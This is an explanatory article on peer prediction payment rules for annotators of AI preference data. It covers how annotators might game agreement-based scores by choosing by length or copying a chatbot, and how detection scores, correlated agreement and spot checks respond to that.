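score = agreement − [f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)]

If the better response is equally likely to come first or second, the average scores are:

| What both annotators do | Agreement on shared items | Agreement expected by chance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always choose the first response | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flip coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |

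Annotators who guess at random earn no more by favoring one response. If both choose the first response at random 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of items, and the rule subtracts that 58%.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if everyone else reads carefully and answers honestly, an annotator does best to do the same, provided each point is worth enough money to justify the effort. They also proved that no annotator earns more under any other stable pattern of behaviour. Annotators earn the same under one other pattern, in which everyone reads carefully and then reports the opposite of what they think, but they are unlikely to settle on it.

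Flipping coins is also stable if everyone does it, because a careful annotator whose partner never reads earns nothing for the effort. In the coin-flip model, two annotators with commitment rates η₁ and η₂ earn an average of 0.18η₁η₂ points. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that a few trusted annotators, whom the others cannot identify, are enough to break this pattern. But the payments may have to be very large. If reading an item takes 10 cents' worth of effort, a point has to be worth about 56 cents when all partners are careful, and more than $55 when only one partner in 100 is.

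The proofs assume that each item has a correct answer, and that careful annotators find it more often than not. They also assume that items look alike until someone reads them, that annotators don't collude, and that an annotator who makes no effort learns nothing about the item. Preference data can violate all of these assumptions.

The scores are noisy too. If the developer compares each shared item with one other item from each annotator, someone flipping coins will outscore a careful annotator about 20% of the time over 20 shared items and about 3% of the time over 100. This matters if the developer pays a bonus only for scores above a threshold, because an annotator may then care about the spread of scores as well as the average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) examines this problem for rules with simple scores and seeks a stronger guarantee for honest annotators than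 a higher average score.

When annotators choose between two responses, a simpler defence against people who always click on the first one is to shuffle the order separately for each annotator. Two such people then choose the same response only half the time. Labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" have no order to shuffle, so the developer still needs the subtraction for them.

### Graded answers and linked comparisons

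On some interfaces, annotators rate how much better a response is, which can give them a reason to be vague. Suppose they choose between "much better" and "slightly better" for either response, and use all four answers equally often. Two careful annotators prefer the same response 80% of the time but give the same answer only 44% of the time. Chance agreement is 25%, so they earn 0.19 by answering honestly. If both always say "much better" for the response they prefer, they agree 80% of the time against a chance rate of 50%, and earn 0.30.

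Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) solved this problem in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* with a rule called correlated agreement. It counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. In the example, "much better" and "slightly better" for the same response would match, so honest annotators would also earn 0.30. The researchers proved that no strategy pays more than honesty under this rule, and that answering without reading always pays less. However, annotators who ignore the difference between "much" and "slightly" still earn as much as those who report it.

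The problem is common in graded judgements. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments by students on online courses, covering 104 questions. About a third of the questions with three possible grades met the condition under which the basic rule works, and none of the questions with more grades did. The developer can use the labels to estimate which answers tend to occur together, with half of the items setting the rule for the other half, but this requires many items.

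Comparisons can also depend on one another. If most people prefer response A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C, so the three comparisons are not interchangeable. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this dependence in a payment rule. An annotator who prefers A to B has some evidence that A is good and B is bad, so other people are more likely to prefer C to B than C to A. The rule therefore rewards the annotator if a second person prefers C to B, and penalises them if a third prefers C to A.

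Under this rule, an annotator needs to judge only one pair, and always choosing the first response earns nothing. But the developer needs a third response to the same prompt and labels for all the linked pairs, which could require up to six times as many comparisons. Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing data about sushi and music, without using it to pay anyone, and found that it gave people a stronger incentive to be honest than to misreport.

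### Taste, close calls and shortcuts

Honest people with unusual tastes do badly under the basic rule. An annotator who reads carefully but prefers the opposite of what most people prefer agrees with a typical partner 32% of the time and scores −0.18. This person would earn more by flipping coins, and would earn the full 0.18 by reading carefully and then reporting the opposite of their own view. Someone whose taste is opposite on only a quarter of the items would earn 0.09, half as much as a typical annotator who works just as hard. The rule would therefore reward people for hiding minority views, even when the developer wants labels to represent the public.

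The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, is more favourable to minorities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If 30% choose the friendly landlord message but the average prediction was 20%, the people who chose it gain despite being in the minority. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who do not share a view tend to underestimate how common it is.

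Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the truth serum needs very many people to answer each question, whereas developers often buy one label per item. A later version works with small groups, but everyone can earn the maximum by giving the same answer. Both versions also require a prediction, which adds work to every item.

On close comparisons, even careful annotators with ordinary tastes seldom agree much more often than chance would predict. If careful annotators split 90 to 10 on an item, their average score is 0.32. At 70 to 30 it is 0.08, and at 55 to 45 it is 0.005. To cover 10 cents' worth of effort, a point would have to be worth 31 cents on the first item and $20 on the last. An annotator who can tell at a glance that two responses are similar therefore has almost no financial reason to read them.

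Shortcuts that depend on the item are even more dangerous. The rule removes the reward for always choosing the first response because that choice is the same for every item. It still rewards always choosing the longer response, which is sometimes first and sometimes second. Two annotators who do this agree 100% of the time, against a chance rate of 50%, and earn 0.50 each, nearly three times what two careful readers each earn.

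An annotator who took this shortcut alone would earn less than careful readers do. Suppose careful readers choose the longer response 60% of the time. The shortcut then earns 0.10 with a careful partner, while reading earns 0.18. But once more than a sixth of partners also choose by length, the shortcut pays better than reading, even before counting the effort saved. Annotators could discover this individually by experimenting, without conspiring.

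Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this weakness is general. In their example, students grading essays can see the length and the grammatical mistakes without following the argument. A rule that uses only the students' grades, with no prior knowledge of how those grades should be related, cannot distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length. They showed that for any such rule there are situations in which every student would be better off if they all graded on an easy cue such as length.

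### When annotators ask the same chatbot

A chatbot's verdict is a particularly good cue for annotators who want to agree without reading. It varies from item to item, takes seconds to get, and is much the same for everyone who asks. If two annotators copy a chatbot that always gives the same answer to the same pair, they earn 0.50 under the basic rule, as they would by choosing by length.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a score that discounts agreement between annotators who copy a chatbot. The developer has a chatbot label the same items, then groups the items by its answer. The score compares how often annotators agree on a shared item with how often they agree on different items from the same group. In the group where the chatbot chose the first response, annotators who copied it also chose the first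 response every time. They agree as often on different items as on shared ones, so their score is zero.

Careful annotators still earn something if they know more than the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot picks the better response 70% of the time. Among the items where it chose the first response, careful annotators also choose the first response 62% of the time. Two of them would agree by chance 53% of the time on different items from this group, but they agree 68% of the time on shared items.

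| What both annotators do | Basic score | Score within the chatbot's groups |
|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Copy the same chatbot | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always choose the longer response | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Assumes that the chatbot favours longer and shorter responses equally.*

The developer could remove the reward for length by also grouping items according to which response is longer. This only works for shortcuts the developer has thought of, and each extra division leaves fewer items in each group.

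Zhang and colleagues tested their score on 10,461 preference comparisons, each judged by two ordinary annotators and two experts. They replaced some of these people with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common answer. The new score ranked a randomly chosen original annotator above a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for correlated agreement and 68% for the Dawid-Skene method. In the worst tenth of trials, correlated agreement ranked cheats above real annotators more often than not. In all the other trials, the new score ranked the real annotator higher at least about three-quarters of the time.

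The new score works best when the developer queries the same model that the cheats use. When the models differed, much of the agreement between the cheats and other annotators often remained. A developer can't know which chatbot each annotator uses, and annotators could switch to avoid detection. The guarantee also covers only fairly simple cheating, such as copying on some items and answering honestly on the rest. The test treated all the original annotators as careful, although some of them may have been cheating already.

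Better chatbots would also weaken the incentive. If the chatbot picked the better response 95% of the time, careful annotators would earn only 0.03, because their reading would add little to its answer. The developer would then need fewer human labels on ordinary comparisons, but would still want people to read closely to find the chatbot's remaining mistakes.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a 2026 paper, instead uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. One model tries to predict a second model's answer from a third's. This requires no human effort, so it offers no evidence about how annotators would respond to such payments.

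### How people play the game

People may not behave as the proofs assume, even when honesty pays best. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested an earlier peer prediction rule on Mechanical Turk, with 1,988 people playing 861 games. Each person played a child at Halloween who received one of two kinds of sweet from a house. The sweet was a clue to what the other children had received there. A clown then asked the players which sweet they had, and paid them according to how their claims compared. Players could not talk to one another, but they could see a summary of earlier claims.

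In the first version, honest players could expect 91 cents a round, while a group that always claimed the same sweet could earn $1.50 each. By the end, all the players were making the best-paid claim regardless of what they had received in about 46% of the games, and all were honest in only about 5%. In the second version, the two sweets paid equally well as a common claim, which should have made it harder to settle on one, but in 36% of the games all the players ended up claiming the sweet that was slightly more common.

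The researchers then tried to discourage this kind of coordination. In one version, identical claims paid only 15 cents, compared with an expected 50 cents for honesty. Players mostly stopped making identical claims, but no group settled on honesty. When people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, two-thirds were honest throughout.

The experiment shows that people can quickly learn to exploit a peer prediction rule, but it also made honesty unusually easy when there was no such rule. Players saw their sweet on the screen, so telling the truth took no effort, whereas an annotator has to read two responses before having anything to report. The instructions also made clear that false claims were acceptable. The flat-pay group differed in more than pay, since its players had no partners to respond to. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also notes that the game's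 setup made it very easy to exploit.

Other results are more favourable. Garcin and Faltings (2014) found in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets on a platform for opinion polls. In a survey that Gao, Mao and colleagues describe, psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices under the Bayesian truth serum than in a control group. Shaw and colleagues also described the truth serum to workers in their trial to make them think about their peers' answers. None of these studies shows that peer prediction makes people read long responses more carefully week after week.

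### Checking a few items instead

Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks by the employer as too wasteful. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared two schemes in which a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, also judges a random share of the items. Both schemes reward people for matching the evaluator on those items. On the remaining items, one scheme uses peer prediction and the other pays a fixed amount.

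A proof covering all the peer prediction rules examined shows that a fixed payment with checks needs no more checks than a combination of checks and peer prediction. The fixed payment also gives a stronger guarantee, because with enough checks, careful work is each person's best choice whatever anyone else does. Under peer prediction, the best choice depends on what other people do. If everyone else takes a shortcut, the checks have to outweigh the reward for taking it too.

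In the example of the longer response, suppose that annotators value the effort of reading an item at 10 cents, each point pays $5, and the evaluator judges like any other careful reader. On a checked item, reading earns 0.18 points and going by length earns 0.10. If the developer pays a fixed amount for unchecked items, checking 25% of items is enough to make reading worthwhile. If the developer uses peer prediction for unchecked items instead, annotators who all go by length earn 0.50 points on each one, and the developer would have to check at least 85% of items before reading paid them better.

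Even 25% is a lot of expert time. Raising the stake to $20 a point would reduce it to about 6%, but luck would then have a larger effect on what each annotator earned. The comparison also ignores the total cost of the rewards, which is reasonable for grades or points but not for wages. It assumes, too, that careful readers match the evaluator more often than people taking the shortcut. For preference labels, where an expert's taste may differ from a careful annotator's, the developer would have to choose the items to check as carefully as it would choose gold questions.

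No published trial appears to have tested peer prediction pay with annotators who produce preference labels for training. Liu and colleagues think contracts that compare annotators with each other suit this work poorly, because annotators differ and no item has a true label. The simulation by Zhang and colleagues comes closest, but it scored existing human labels, so it could not show how annotators would respond to such pay. A trial would have to measure more than agreement, because agreement would rise whether annotators read more closely or all used the same chatbot. It would need response pairs with planted errors that annotators could not detect by comparing length or asking a chatbot.
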